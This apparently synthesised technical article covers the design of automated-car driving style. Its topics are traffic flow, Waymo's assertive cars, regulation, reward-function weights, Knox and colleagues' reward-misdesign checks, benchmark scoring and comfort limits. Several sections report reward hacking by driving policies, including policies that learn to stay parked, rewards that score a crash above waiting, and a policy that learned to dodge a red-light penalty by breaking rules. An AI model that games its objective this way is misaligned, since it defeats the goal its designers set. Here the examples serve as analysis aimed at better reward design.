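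Simulations with more realistic drivers give similar figures. In 2012 the Californian researchers Steven Shladover, Dongyan Su and Xiao-Yun Lu simulated a motorway lane using the gaps that people had chosen with adaptive cruise control. Capacity stayed at roughly 2,000 cars an hour regardless of how many cars had the system. It reached nearly 4,000 only when every car could also communicate and follow more closely.

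Automated cars can also improve traffic flow by driving smoothly. In dense traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the queue. In *Flow*, Cathy Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies that raise the average speed of all simulated cars, including those driven by humans. With 4 to 7% of cars automated, the average speed rose by up to 57% compared with human drivers alone. On a circular road with a fixed number of cars, flow rises in proportion to average speed.

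The learned policy removed stop-and-go waves entirely on a single-lane ring. A car can do this by leaving enough room to absorb the braking ahead and then closing the gap slowly. Its passengers get a smoother ride, and the drivers behind it save time. However, no one can cut into the gap on a single-lane road, so the result may not carry over to a busy motorway.

### How hesitation invites cut-ins and rear-end crashes

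On a road with several lanes, other drivers can move into a long gap. At 50 km/h, a 3-second gap is about 42 metres. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it, the automated car has 18 metres left, or 1.3 seconds. To restore its 3-second gap, it has to drop back another 23 metres. Slowing to 40 km/h does this in a little over 8 seconds, but the driver behind has to slow down as well, and another car may move into the new gap. A car that accepts a shorter gap and returns to 3 seconds gradually would disturb the traffic less.

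Hesitation at junctions can cause a more direct conflict. Suppose the automated car starts to pull out, then stops. The driver behind is looking at the crossing traffic and has already begun to roll forward at 10 km/h. If they are 2 metres behind, they will hit the car in 0.7 seconds, which is too little time for most people to notice and brake. Waiting from the start would have been safer, and completing the turn might have been too.

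In the early years of automated-car testing in California, the most common type of reported crash was another driver hitting the automated car from behind. The automated car's hesitation may explain some of these crashes, but any car can be hit while stopping at a red light, so the total does not show how many a bolder style would have prevented. Bolder driving could also cause other types of crashes, with worse injuries.

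### Waymo's more assertive cars

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

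Bindley gives examples of both the benefits and the drawbacks of the change. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown because she had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now found them as capable as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars alarmingly close. A Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he was out of its way. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn.

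These are anecdotes, and some of the behaviour may have been a mistake. Waymo did not comment on the specific incidents. One resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a junction without stopping, but the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

When the article appeared, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its analysis covered more than 270 million miles, and Waymo estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Neither the crash reduction nor the injury estimate isolates the effect of the new style. The number of avoided injuries grows as long as the cars are safer than human drivers, even if they have become somewhat less safe. Crash rates in one city before and after each software change would be better evidence,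 but they would not include incidents in which a pedestrian was startled but unhurt.

MotorBiscuit also reports that the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly drove around stopped school buses, and that schools in Austin reported 19 violations. Waymo said a software update could fix the problem. It is not clear that the more assertive style caused it, but passing a school bus with its stop sign out is dangerous even if few crashes result.

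### What the law leaves to the designer

Traffic law sets the speed limit, bans certain manoeuvres and requires drivers to give way in some situations. It usually has few rules on how briskly to pull away or how long to wait for a comfortable gap at a junction. A designer can therefore make a car gentler or brisker without breaking the law, but the car must still obey a 30 km/h sign or a ban on overtaking cyclists.

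Rules can also conflict. Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers must not cross the line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. Waymo's cars now go around the truck, as a human driver would. The designer still has to decide how long the car should wait before passing and how clear the oncoming lane must be.

European vehicle-approval rules restrict driving style more directly. A United Nations regulation limits the lateral acceleration that driver-assistance systems may cause, and Tesla asked for an exemption from this limit and for permission to exceed detected speed limits. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) argues that Tesla's speed-offset function breaches UN and EU rules and has urged governments to reject it.

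In November 2026, the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which its FSD system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The new conditions also require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). In a 30 km/h zone, the new margin lowers the highest permitted speed from 45 to 33 km/h if the car identifies the limit correctly. If it mistakes the limit for 50 km/h and applies the margin to that figure, it could still drive at 55 km/h. An EU meeting scheduled for 15 December may consider approving the system across the bloc (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*).

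Legal responsibility also depends on whether the car has a driver. RDW classes Tesla's system as driver assistance, so the person at the wheel remains responsible even when the software chooses the speed. The Waymo in San Bruno had no driver, and California police could not yet ticket a driverless car. The police contacted the company, which apologised and promised to look into it.

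## How are comfort and delay written into a policy's objective?

Traffic law leaves much of driving style open, so the developers of a learned policy have to settle it themselves. In reinforcement learning they do this through the reward function. They usually write a term for each thing they care about and add the terms up:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

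The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the studies they reviewed add up the terms without weights, and that nine have no comfort term. Even without weights, the choice of units affects how much each term counts. For example, measuring speed in km/h instead of m/s makes a speed term count 3.6 times as much.

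### Typical terms

The table lists the terms of two recent reward functions before weighting, along with a simple time penalty. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, used a simulated city street to train the fast and comfort modes described earlier. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, trained policies to follow other cars and obey traffic lights.

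| Term | Points per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (Braoui and colleagues) | speed ÷ speed limit | 0.8 at 40 km/h where the limit is 50 |
| Time | a fixed charge, such as −0.1 | −1 per second with steps of 0.1 s |
| Time to collision (Braoui and colleagues) | ln(time ÷ 2 s) below 2 s, otherwise 0 | −0.69 at 1 s |
| Time to collision (Kumar and colleagues) | (time ÷ 4 s)² − 1 below 4 s, otherwise 0 | −0.94 at 1 s |
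| Time gap (Braoui and colleagues) | a curve that peaks at about 1.3 s | 0.66 at the peak, 0.09 at 3 s |
| Following distance (Kumar and colleagues) | a curve that peaks at 2 m + 1.5 s × speed | at 50 km/h, 1 at 23 m and 0.79 at 11 or 46 m |
| Acceleration (Kumar and colleagues) | −√(acceleration ÷ 2 m/s²) | −0.71 at 1 m/s² |
| Jerk (Braoui and colleagues) | −jerk² | −1 at 1 m/s³, −4 at 2 m/s³ |
| Jerk (Kumar and colleagues) | −(jerk ÷ 150 m/s³)^¼ | −0.29 at 1 m/s³, −0.34 at 2 m/s³ |

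Small choices in these formulas affect driving style. A car closing on another at 5 m/s starts to be penalised 10 metres away if the time-to-collision threshold is 2 seconds, but 20 metres away if it is 4 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues base the reward on following distance rather than time gap because the time gap becomes very large as a car slows to a stop. A car moving at 1 m/s, 5 metres behind another, has a time gap of 5 seconds, so a reward for short time gaps would push it even closer.

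How much a term matters depends on its formula as well as its weight. Kumar and colleagues give jerk and speeding the same weight, 2. But the penalty for a jerk of 1 m/s³ is 0.57 points per step, while the penalty for driving 10% over the limit is only 0.02, because the speeding term divides the excess speed by the limit and squares the result.

The discount factor γ also affects the balance between comfort and delay, because discomfort is immediate and much of the time saved comes later. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that *CIRL*, a driving system from 2018 by Liang and colleagues, used γ = 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds. With these settings, a point earned one second later counts for 0.35 of a point now, and a point earned five seconds later counts for 0.005. A policy trained this way has almost no reason to accept a jolt now in order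 to catch a green light ten seconds later.

### How hard should the car pull away?

A simple case shows how the weights determine acceleration. Suppose a reward subtracts w_t points for each second of delay, and w_c times the squared acceleration for each second of discomfort. A car that pulls away at a steady rate a to a speed v falls v/(2a) seconds behind. It accelerates for v/a seconds and loses w_c·a² points in each of them, or w_c·a·v in all. The total cost is

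w_t·v/(2a) + w_c·a·v

Harder acceleration makes the delay cheaper and the discomfort more expensive. The total is lowest when

a = √(w_t/(2w_c))

The target speed v drops out, so the best acceleration is the same whether the target is 30 or 50 km/h. It depends only on the ratio of the weights, so multiplying both by ten does not change it.

With w_t = 1 and w_c = 1/8, the best acceleration is 2 m/s². Each second of accelerating at that rate adds a discomfort penalty equal to the penalty for half a second of delay. Reaching 50 km/h adds about 3.5 points for delay and 3.5 for discomfort, and the two penalties are always equal at the best acceleration.

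Because of the square root, doubling the time weight raises the acceleration by only 41%, from 2 to 2.8 m/s². Lowering the acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s² requires quadrupling the comfort weight.

Jerk follows a similar rule. Building up to an acceleration a at a steady jerk j, and easing off again, adds a/(2j) seconds of delay. If the reward also subtracts w_j times the squared jerk, these two phases reduce it by a further 2·w_j·a·j points. Ignoring the acceleration penalty, the jerk that maximizes the reward is half the square root of w_t/w_j, or 1 m/s³ when w_t = 1 and w_j = 1/4.

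A trained policy may end up far from these values. Pulling away at 1.4 m/s² instead of 2 raises the total cost by only 6%, so training corrects the difference only weakly. Two policies trained with the same weights could therefore accelerate quite differently.

### Penalties that favour hard acceleration

Gentle acceleration gets a lower total penalty in the example because the penalty grows with the square of the acceleration. A car that accelerates twice as hard reaches the same speed in half the time, so its total penalty is higher only if the penalty per second more than doubles. The table shows the total penalty for reaching 50 km/h under four kinds of penalty, each set to 1 point per second at 1 m/s².

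| Penalty per second | At 1 m/s² | At 2 m/s² | At 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for any acceleration | 13.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Square root of acceleration | 13.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Proportional to acceleration | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Square of acceleration | 13.9 | 27.8 | 41.7 |

Only the squared penalty encourages the car to pull away gently. A proportional penalty favors neither gentle nor hard acceleration, while a fixed penalty per step and a square-root penalty both favor hard acceleration. According to Knox and colleagues, *LeTS-Drive* (Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed penalty, subtracting 0.1 points for each step in which the car accelerates, however hard. Kumar and colleagues use the square root.

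Kumar and colleagues' jerk term has the same problem. Raising the acceleration by 2 m/s² in a single 0.04-second step incurs a penalty of 1.5 points, but doing it smoothly over two seconds incurs 29, because a small penalty applies in each of 50 steps. Even so, their policies drove with less jerk than the human drivers in their data, perhaps because the term does discourage constant small corrections. They also cite de Winkel and colleagues for a strong link between jerk and ride quality, although in that experiment higher jerk was associated with slightly less discomfort.

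A comfort penalty that applies only past a threshold encourages the policy to accelerate up to that threshold. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores comfort as −1 when acceleration or braking reaches a set limit and 0 below it. Below the limit, harder acceleration saves time without a penalty, so the best policy stays just under it. With a limit of 2 m/s², the comfort term doesn't reward the car for pulling away at 1 m/s², even if the passenger would happily accept the delay.

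The flat penalty is the same however far the car exceeds the acceleration limit. If the car can reach 4 m/s², exceeding a limit of 2 m/s² improves the objective whenever the flat penalty per second is less than half the penalty for a second of delay. The best policy then accelerates as hard as it can.

As printed, the formula of Zhou and colleagues subtracts the negative comfort score, which would reward harsh acceleration. The sign is probably a misprint, since they report more comfortable driving than with rival methods.

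Braoui and colleagues also had trouble with a threshold. They first penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light. The car stopped too early when the distance was long, and when it was shortened, the car learned to avoid the penalty and break the rules. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the policy approached a red light as it would a stopped car.

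### A fast policy and a comfortable one

The fast reward used by Braoui and colleagues gives speed and the time gap a weight of 3 each, twice their weights in the comfort reward, and gives jerk no weight. They trained a separate policy with each reward, although a single policy can also learn under many different weights. Each policy made 25 trips along a road with one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing.

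| | Fast policy | Comfort policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 4.508 m/s | 4.396 m/s |
| Average trip time | 352 s | 362 s |
| Average time gap | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Average time to collision | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Average jerk | not reported | 0.205 m/s³ |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

The trip times are counts of one-second simulation steps. The fast policy saved 10 seconds on a trip of about six minutes, or just under 3%. It was quicker at all five traffic levels, by 4 to 15 seconds. If the policies were equally quick, the fast one would be quicker at all five levels by chance about once in 32 tries.

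The large difference between the rewards had little effect on arrival time. Neither policy could overtake, and traffic lights and slower cars delayed both. On an emptier road with more lanes, the same rewards might produce a larger difference in arrival time.

Braoui and colleagues give no jerk figure for the fast policy, so the results don't show how much comfort passengers gained for the extra 10 seconds, though they describe the fast policy as braking and speeding up again more often. The comfort policy's average jerk is also hard to interpret, because the policy could change speed only once a second and in whole metres per second. If the car followed these commands exactly, any jerk was at least 1 m/s³, and the low average means there was none in about four seconds out of five.

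The comfort policy's average time gap was 6.4 seconds, far longer than the 1.3 seconds that earns the most reward. At 6.4 seconds, the time-gap term adds almost nothing to the reward. The policy may have given up that reward because a long gap let it respond to other cars' braking without jerk. Slow traffic also inflates the average, since even a short distance is a long time gap at walking pace.

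### Why some trained cars barely move

When every term in a reward is a penalty, a policy may score highest by staying parked. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) compared their own reward with 14 others in the CARLA simulator. Two policies trained only with a penalty for collisions averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, and scored 0.01 out of 1 for route completion. Under such a reward, a parked car that hits nothing scores zero, the highest possible total, so a policy that crashes often early in training learns to stop moving and then gets no practice at driving well.

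A time penalty encourages the car to keep moving, but it can also make crashing score higher than waiting if the simulated trip ends at the first collision. Knox and colleagues list a 2019 reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka that subtracts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision. Ignoring its other terms and discounting, a car that would otherwise wait more than ten seconds behind a broken-down van would score higher by hitting it. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem with a blocked road.

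Rewarding speed is a more direct way to get the car moving. Wasif and colleagues multiply four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, lane position, heading and sideways stability. A car that scores zero on any one earns nothing from the product, so it can't make up for poor steering with speed. With the full reward, their policy averaged 19.4 km/h and scored 0.98 for route completion. Without the product, it averaged 0.58 km/h.

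But rewarding progress isn't always enough. Another policy in the comparison was rewarded for progress and overtaking but averaged only 1.25 km/h. Wasif and colleagues trained all the policies with the same network and settings, which may not have suited every reward.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks to find faults in a reward before anyone relies on it. They applied them to 19 publications on autonomous driving and studied ten of these in detail. They treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other four as a warning.

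| What to look for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Points for behaviour instead of results | 13 of 19 rewards clearly had them |
| A ranking of trips that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of crash risk | the other 2 tolerated a crash every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | a racing policy kept to the middle of the track even where this was not the best line |
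| Missing results | no count; ignoring the passenger's experience is one example |
| Results counted twice | no count; separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would overlap |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | all 8 research teams that described their process had done so |
| An incomplete description | only 1 of 10 publications described the training task fully |

Reward shaping, which gives a policy points for behaviour that should lead to good driving, can produce an aggressive style that saves no time. For example, a 2019 reward by Min, Kim and Huh adds 0.5 points for each car overtaken and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. Overtaking one car in a queue saves about two seconds, and the policy keeps its points even if the next red light cancels that saving.

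In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe form of shaping. The developer gives each situation a value Φ, and at every step the policy receives an extra

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

If Φ rises as the car nears its destination, the policy receives extra reward along the way. Over a whole trip, these extra rewards cancel out except for the values of Φ at the start and end, so they don't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none of the publications they came from discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

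Comfort terms are harder to classify. A penalty for changing lanes is reward shaping if it is meant to teach safe driving, and it may discourage the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. But passengers may dislike lane changes in themselves, in which case the penalty measures a real outcome, their discomfort.

### How much crash risk does a reward allow?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. People would readily prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards the researchers could test scored the crash higher, usually because the reward for completing half the trip outweighed the collision penalty. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

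The remaining two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point for each. This is the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues, for crossing a junction, subtracts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Waiting for the full 20 seconds allowed scores −1, crossing in 4 seconds scores 0.8, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting score the same when

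−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 0.11 kilometres. For *LeTS-Drive*, the indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per crash, the strictest of the nine, but Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

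The reward for crossing a junction also penalizes delay, subtracting 0.05 points for each second of waiting. A crash scores 10.9 points less than a successful crossing. At a busy junction, bolder driving might save 13 seconds, which would raise the policy's expected reward even with a crash risk of up to 6%.

A much larger collision penalty can teach an unskilled policy to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

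### Do newer rewards pass?

At least two recent rewards still fail some of these checks. In the 2026 reward of Braoui and colleagues, a car loses 10 points for each second it stands still without a reason and 50 points for a collision, so five seconds of needless waiting carry the same penalty as a crash. A car that stayed parked for a six-minute trip would score about −3,600, far less than one that crashed halfway, so driving would score better than staying parked at any crash rate.

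Kumar and colleagues also score a collision as −50 and give 1.5 points for each 0.04-second step of perfect following. If the collision term has a weight of 1, 1.3 seconds of perfect following offsets a crash. A parked car with nobody ahead earns almost nothing.

Both teams set at least some of their values by trial and error, and both reward a particular following distance or time gap, which is a form of shaping. Shaping seems common elsewhere. In the 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues, penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most frequent terms. Braoui and colleagues do better on the last check because they publish their reward formulas, discount factor and step length.

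Despite these faults, a safe trip still scores higher than a crash under both rewards, and neither policy of Braoui and colleagues hit anything in its 25 trips. The danger comes when the car has to choose between waiting and taking a risk. Tests this short can't show how often that choice leads to a crash. Even a policy that crashed once every 40 kilometres on average would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 25 trips of about 1.5 kilometres without a collision. Kumar and colleagues don't rely on the reward alone, since their system brakes at its maximum rate whenever the gap becomes too short.

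### Pricing comfort, time and risk

Developers often tune weights by trial and error because they have no common unit for seconds, jerk and collisions. Knox and colleagues propose money as that unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If, for illustration, a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, the 13 seconds saved at a junction are worth 6.5 cents. That would justify increasing the risk of death by at most about 1 in 180 million. Most crashes kill nobody, but a 6% crash risk would still be far too high by this calculation.

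No government publishes a similar price for a smooth ride, so developers would have to infer it from passengers' choices. Suppose a passenger has no preference between a ride at 1 m/s² and one at 2 m/s² that is 7 seconds quicker per stop. If each second of delay carries a penalty of 1 point, the model for pulling away, extended to braking, gives a comfort weight of 1/4 and a best acceleration of 1.4 m/s² for this passenger. One such comparison is weak evidence, but several with different time savings would show whether the squared penalty fits.

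Some things passengers care about are harder to put in a formula. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes late but safely, frightening a passenger who can't tell whether the driver has seen the danger. Ratings after each ride would capture some of this, but Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers use the service again may be a better measure.

Rewarding progress by the metre has a similar problem, because a policy that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and declines the rest. Most passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway. A penalty per second also doesn't account for appointments, whereas the scheduling-cost model does.

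### What benchmark scores reward

Researchers compare driving software using benchmark scores, which are also weighted sums, so the weights influence which driving style looks best. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real driving. The planner scores the comfort of each possible path as either 0 or 1, as does nuPlan's own score for simulated driving.

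The nuPlan score is a weighted average in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, keeping to the speed limit has 4 and comfort has 2. Serious failures, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, reduce the whole score, often to zero. NAVSIM, a related benchmark that scores four-second plans, originally used the same weights for progress, time to collision and comfort.

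To pass nuPlan's comfort test, a car must speed up at no more than 2.40 m/s², brake at no more than 4.05 m/s², and keep its lateral acceleration below 4.89 m/s² and its longitudinal jerk below 4.13 m/s³. The test also limits total jerk and how sharply the car turns. The original NAVSIM score uses the same limits. They are loose for a comfort test, since the aggressive comfort envelope of Bae and colleagues allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking and 3.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

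Within these limits, driving more gently doesn't raise a planner's score, and may lower it by reducing progress. nuPlan measures progress against the human driver in the recording and gives no extra credit for going further. Suppose the human accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² to 50 km/h and covers 160 metres in a 15-second scenario. A planner that accelerates at 1 m/s² to the same speed covers 112 metres and loses about 9 points out of 100, even though both pass the comfort test.

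nuPlan deducts 12.5 points when a planner breaks a comfort limit, the same as for falling 40% short of the human driver's progress. The penalty is the same however far the planner exceeds the limit. A planner that brakes at 4 m/s² for every red light can still get the full comfort score if it stays within the other limits.

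## Can comfort be guaranteed by limiting what the policy may do?

A policy trained with a comfort penalty will still choose a burst of hard acceleration whenever it saves enough delay to outweigh the penalty. A higher penalty makes such bursts rarer but, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out, never rules them out. They propose forbidding them by giving the policy only actions that stay within the comfort envelope.

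### Three ways to enforce the limits

In the simulator that Rothenhäusler and colleagues used, a policy normally picks one of 91 actions every tenth of a second. Each action combines one of seven accelerations with one of 13 steering rates (how fast the front wheels turn left or right). No action restricts the next one, so a car can switch from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 4 m/s² within a tenth of a second, which is a jerk of 80 m/s³.

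One way to prevent this is to let the policy command jerk instead of acceleration. The software integrates the jerk to get the acceleration, which it caps at the limit. The limit is simple to enforce, but the policy is harder to learn because each action has a small and delayed effect. One step of jerk at 1.5 m/s³ changes the car's position by only about 7 centimetres over the next second, and the policy must later command the opposite jerk to end the manoeuvre.

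With clipping, the policy still commands acceleration and steering rate, and the software replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. With re-spacing, the software first calculates the permitted range at each step, then spreads the seven accelerations and 13 steering rates across it. The middle action repeats the previous command whenever the limits allow it. The drawback is that the same action can produce a sharp turn at walking pace and a slight one on a motorway, so the policy also receives the previous command and the current limits as inputs.

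*Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws the same distinction between correcting an action after the policy chooses it and restricting the choice beforehand. Restricting the choice also works for policies that output continuous values instead of picking from a list. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested three versions of this approach on four benchmarks, and two of the versions performed best.

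### Why clipping loses fine steering at speed

At a steady speed v, the lateral acceleration of a car is

v² × tan(wheel angle) / L

where L is the distance between the axles. For small angles, the largest permitted wheel angle is therefore about L × limit / v², so doubling the speed cuts it to a quarter. The limit on lateral jerk narrows the permitted steering rate in the same way.

The table shows the effect for a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, using the aggressive limits of Bae and colleagues, 3.5 m/s² for acceleration and 1.5 m/s³ for jerk. For illustration, the 13 steering rates run from −30 to +30 degrees per second in steps of 5, and the car starts by driving straight.

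| Speed | Largest wheel angle | Largest steering rate | Different steering rates after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 17.6° | 7.8° per second | 5 |
| 50 km/h | 2.9° | 1.2° per second | 3 |
| 100 km/h | 0.7° | 0.3° per second | 3 |

At 50 km/h, six of the 13 actions steer left at the same rate, six steer right at the same rate, and one keeps the steering angle constant. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse. With re-spacing, the car still has 13 different steering rates at this speed, about 0.2 degrees per second apart.

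The limits on acceleration and steering interact, because speeding up in a bend raises the lateral acceleration even if the wheels stay at the same angle. At every step, the software calculates which accelerations are allowed for each of 17 steering rates. It then selects a large rectangle of combinations that are all within the limits, and the policy can choose only from these. This prevents the policy from choosing a forbidden combination, but it also rules out some permitted ones.

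### Testing the limits in simulation

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested six vehicle models in PufferDrive, a simulator that shows traffic from above and recreates scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Three of the models had no comfort limits, and the other three used limited jerk, clipping or re-spacing. They trained a policy for each model by reinforcement learning for 2 billion steps, repeating the training with three random seeds. They trained on 80,000 scenes and tested on another 10,000.

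The policy controls every vehicle in a scene at once. A run lasts at most 9.1 seconds, and the simulator removes a car when it reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. The reward is simple and includes terms for these three events.

The researchers trained the limited models with two of Bae and colleagues' comfort profiles, aggressive and the tighter normal. The last column is calculated from the others and covers cars still driving when time ran out.

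| Limits | Policy commands | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Still driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acceleration, steering rate | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| None | Acceleration, steering angle | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% | 0.45% |
| None | Jerk | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% | 0.63% |
| Aggressive | Jerk | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% | 0.82% |
| Aggressive | Clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% | 0.75% |
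| Aggressive | Re-spaced | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% | 0.75% |
| Normal | Jerk | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% | 4.02% |
| Normal | Clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% | 4.15% |
| Normal | Re-spaced | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% | 3.85% |

Without clipping or re-spacing, the policies that command acceleration broke the aggressive limits in far more than a quarter of steps, and their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. With either method, violations almost disappeared. The few that remained came from cases such as the steering reaching its mechanical stop, and the worst exceeded the jerk limit by only 0.26%.

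Re-spacing was only slightly better than clipping. With the aggressive profile, it kept more cars on the road, but the difference in collisions was within the variation between seeds. With the normal profile, clipping led to fewer collisions, 2.12% against 2.27%. Grid collapse may do little harm because a policy that can only steer left, hold or steer right can approximate finer steering by switching between these actions several times a second. Re-spacing has a clearer advantage over limited jerk, which had the lowest goal completion with both profiles and let the car leave its route in a slalom test.

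### Do the limits really cost little?

Enforcing the comfort envelope with the aggressive profile more than triples the collision rate, from 0.48% to 1.65%, and nearly triples the share of cars leaving the road. These rates barely differ between seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the normal profile, collisions are nearly five times as common as without limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing the envelope does little harm to performance, since the aggressive profile lowers goal completion by less than two percentage points, but crashes and cars leaving the road account for almost nine-tenths of that drop.

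The comparison is partly unfair to the policies with limits, because a policy without them can avoid a crash with a swerve that no real car could perform. Its collision rate of 0.48% is therefore probably unrealistically low. The researchers also argue that the aggressive profile covers the extremes of human driving and excludes only what goes beyond them.

That argument is doubtful for braking. If the profile has the limits that Bae and colleagues used in simulation, the car can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², less than the 3.0 m/s² at which the median driver brakes for a yellow light. A fairer test would compare the comfort limits with the physical limits of a real car, which can brake at about 8 m/s². Collisions would probably still increase, but less than threefold. The researchers accept that tighter comfort limits reduce a car's ability to react defensively.

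None of these policies is close to safe enough for the road. A collision rate of 1.65% in runs of at most 9.1 seconds works out to at least one crash per car for about every nine minutes of driving. A better policy might respond to danger earlier and need hard braking less often, and the limits would then cause fewer extra crashes.

Because the runs are short, goal completion also measures delay. A car starting from rest 45 metres from its goal arrives in 6.7 seconds at 2 m/s² but needs 9.5 seconds at 1 m/s². The gentler car counts as a failure although it would have arrived less than half a second after the run ended. Tightening the limits from aggressive to normal lowers goal completion by 4.2 points with re-spacing, and three-quarters of that loss comes from cars that were still driving at the end. The aggressive limits therefore mainly reduce safety, and tightening them further mainly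 adds delay. The researchers don't report travel times, so it is unclear whether these cars would have been one second late or thirty.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how comfortable passengers would feel, since nobody rode in the cars or rated the rides. With re-spacing and the aggressive profile, the car's longitudinal acceleration was above the normal limits in about 74% of steps. Nothing led the policy to drive more gently, so it used most of the range it was allowed. A passenger could find the whole ride unpleasant even if the car never violated a limit. Slow swings that cause motion sickness can also stay within the limits, as can following another car too closely.

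Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore recommend combining limits with a reward for a pleasant driving style within them. They did not train a policy with a comfort penalty for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether forbidding discomfort causes more or fewer crashes than penalizing it.

### Capping average discomfort

Constrained reinforcement learning is a compromise between a price and a ban. The developer sets a cap on the average of some cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays under it. The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight λ, and adjusts λ after each round of training:

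new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − cap), but never below 0

Suppose the policy may spend at most 10% of its time braking harshly. If it brakes harshly 15% of the time, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harsh braking. Once the share falls below 10%, λ falls again. In the earlier model of pulling away, the comfort weight had to be four times as large to reduce the best acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s². With a cap, the developer would specify how much discomfort to allow, and training would search for the weight.

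In *Motion Planner with Fixed-Horizon Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Complex Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) capped discomfort directly. They counted a 0.1-second step as harsh if the acceleration exceeded a threshold, apparently 4 m/s², and allowed an average of 10% harsh steps over a ten-step horizon. In a simulated trip through a Boston junction, the policy had 18 harsh steps with the cap and 33 without it, and no collisions in either case.

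Because the trip took 26 seconds, only 7% of its steps were harsh, well below the cap, but a passenger would still have felt a harsh step every 1.5 seconds on average. Two policies that imitated human drivers had only 9 and 12 harsh steps, but they also had two and three collisions, respectively.

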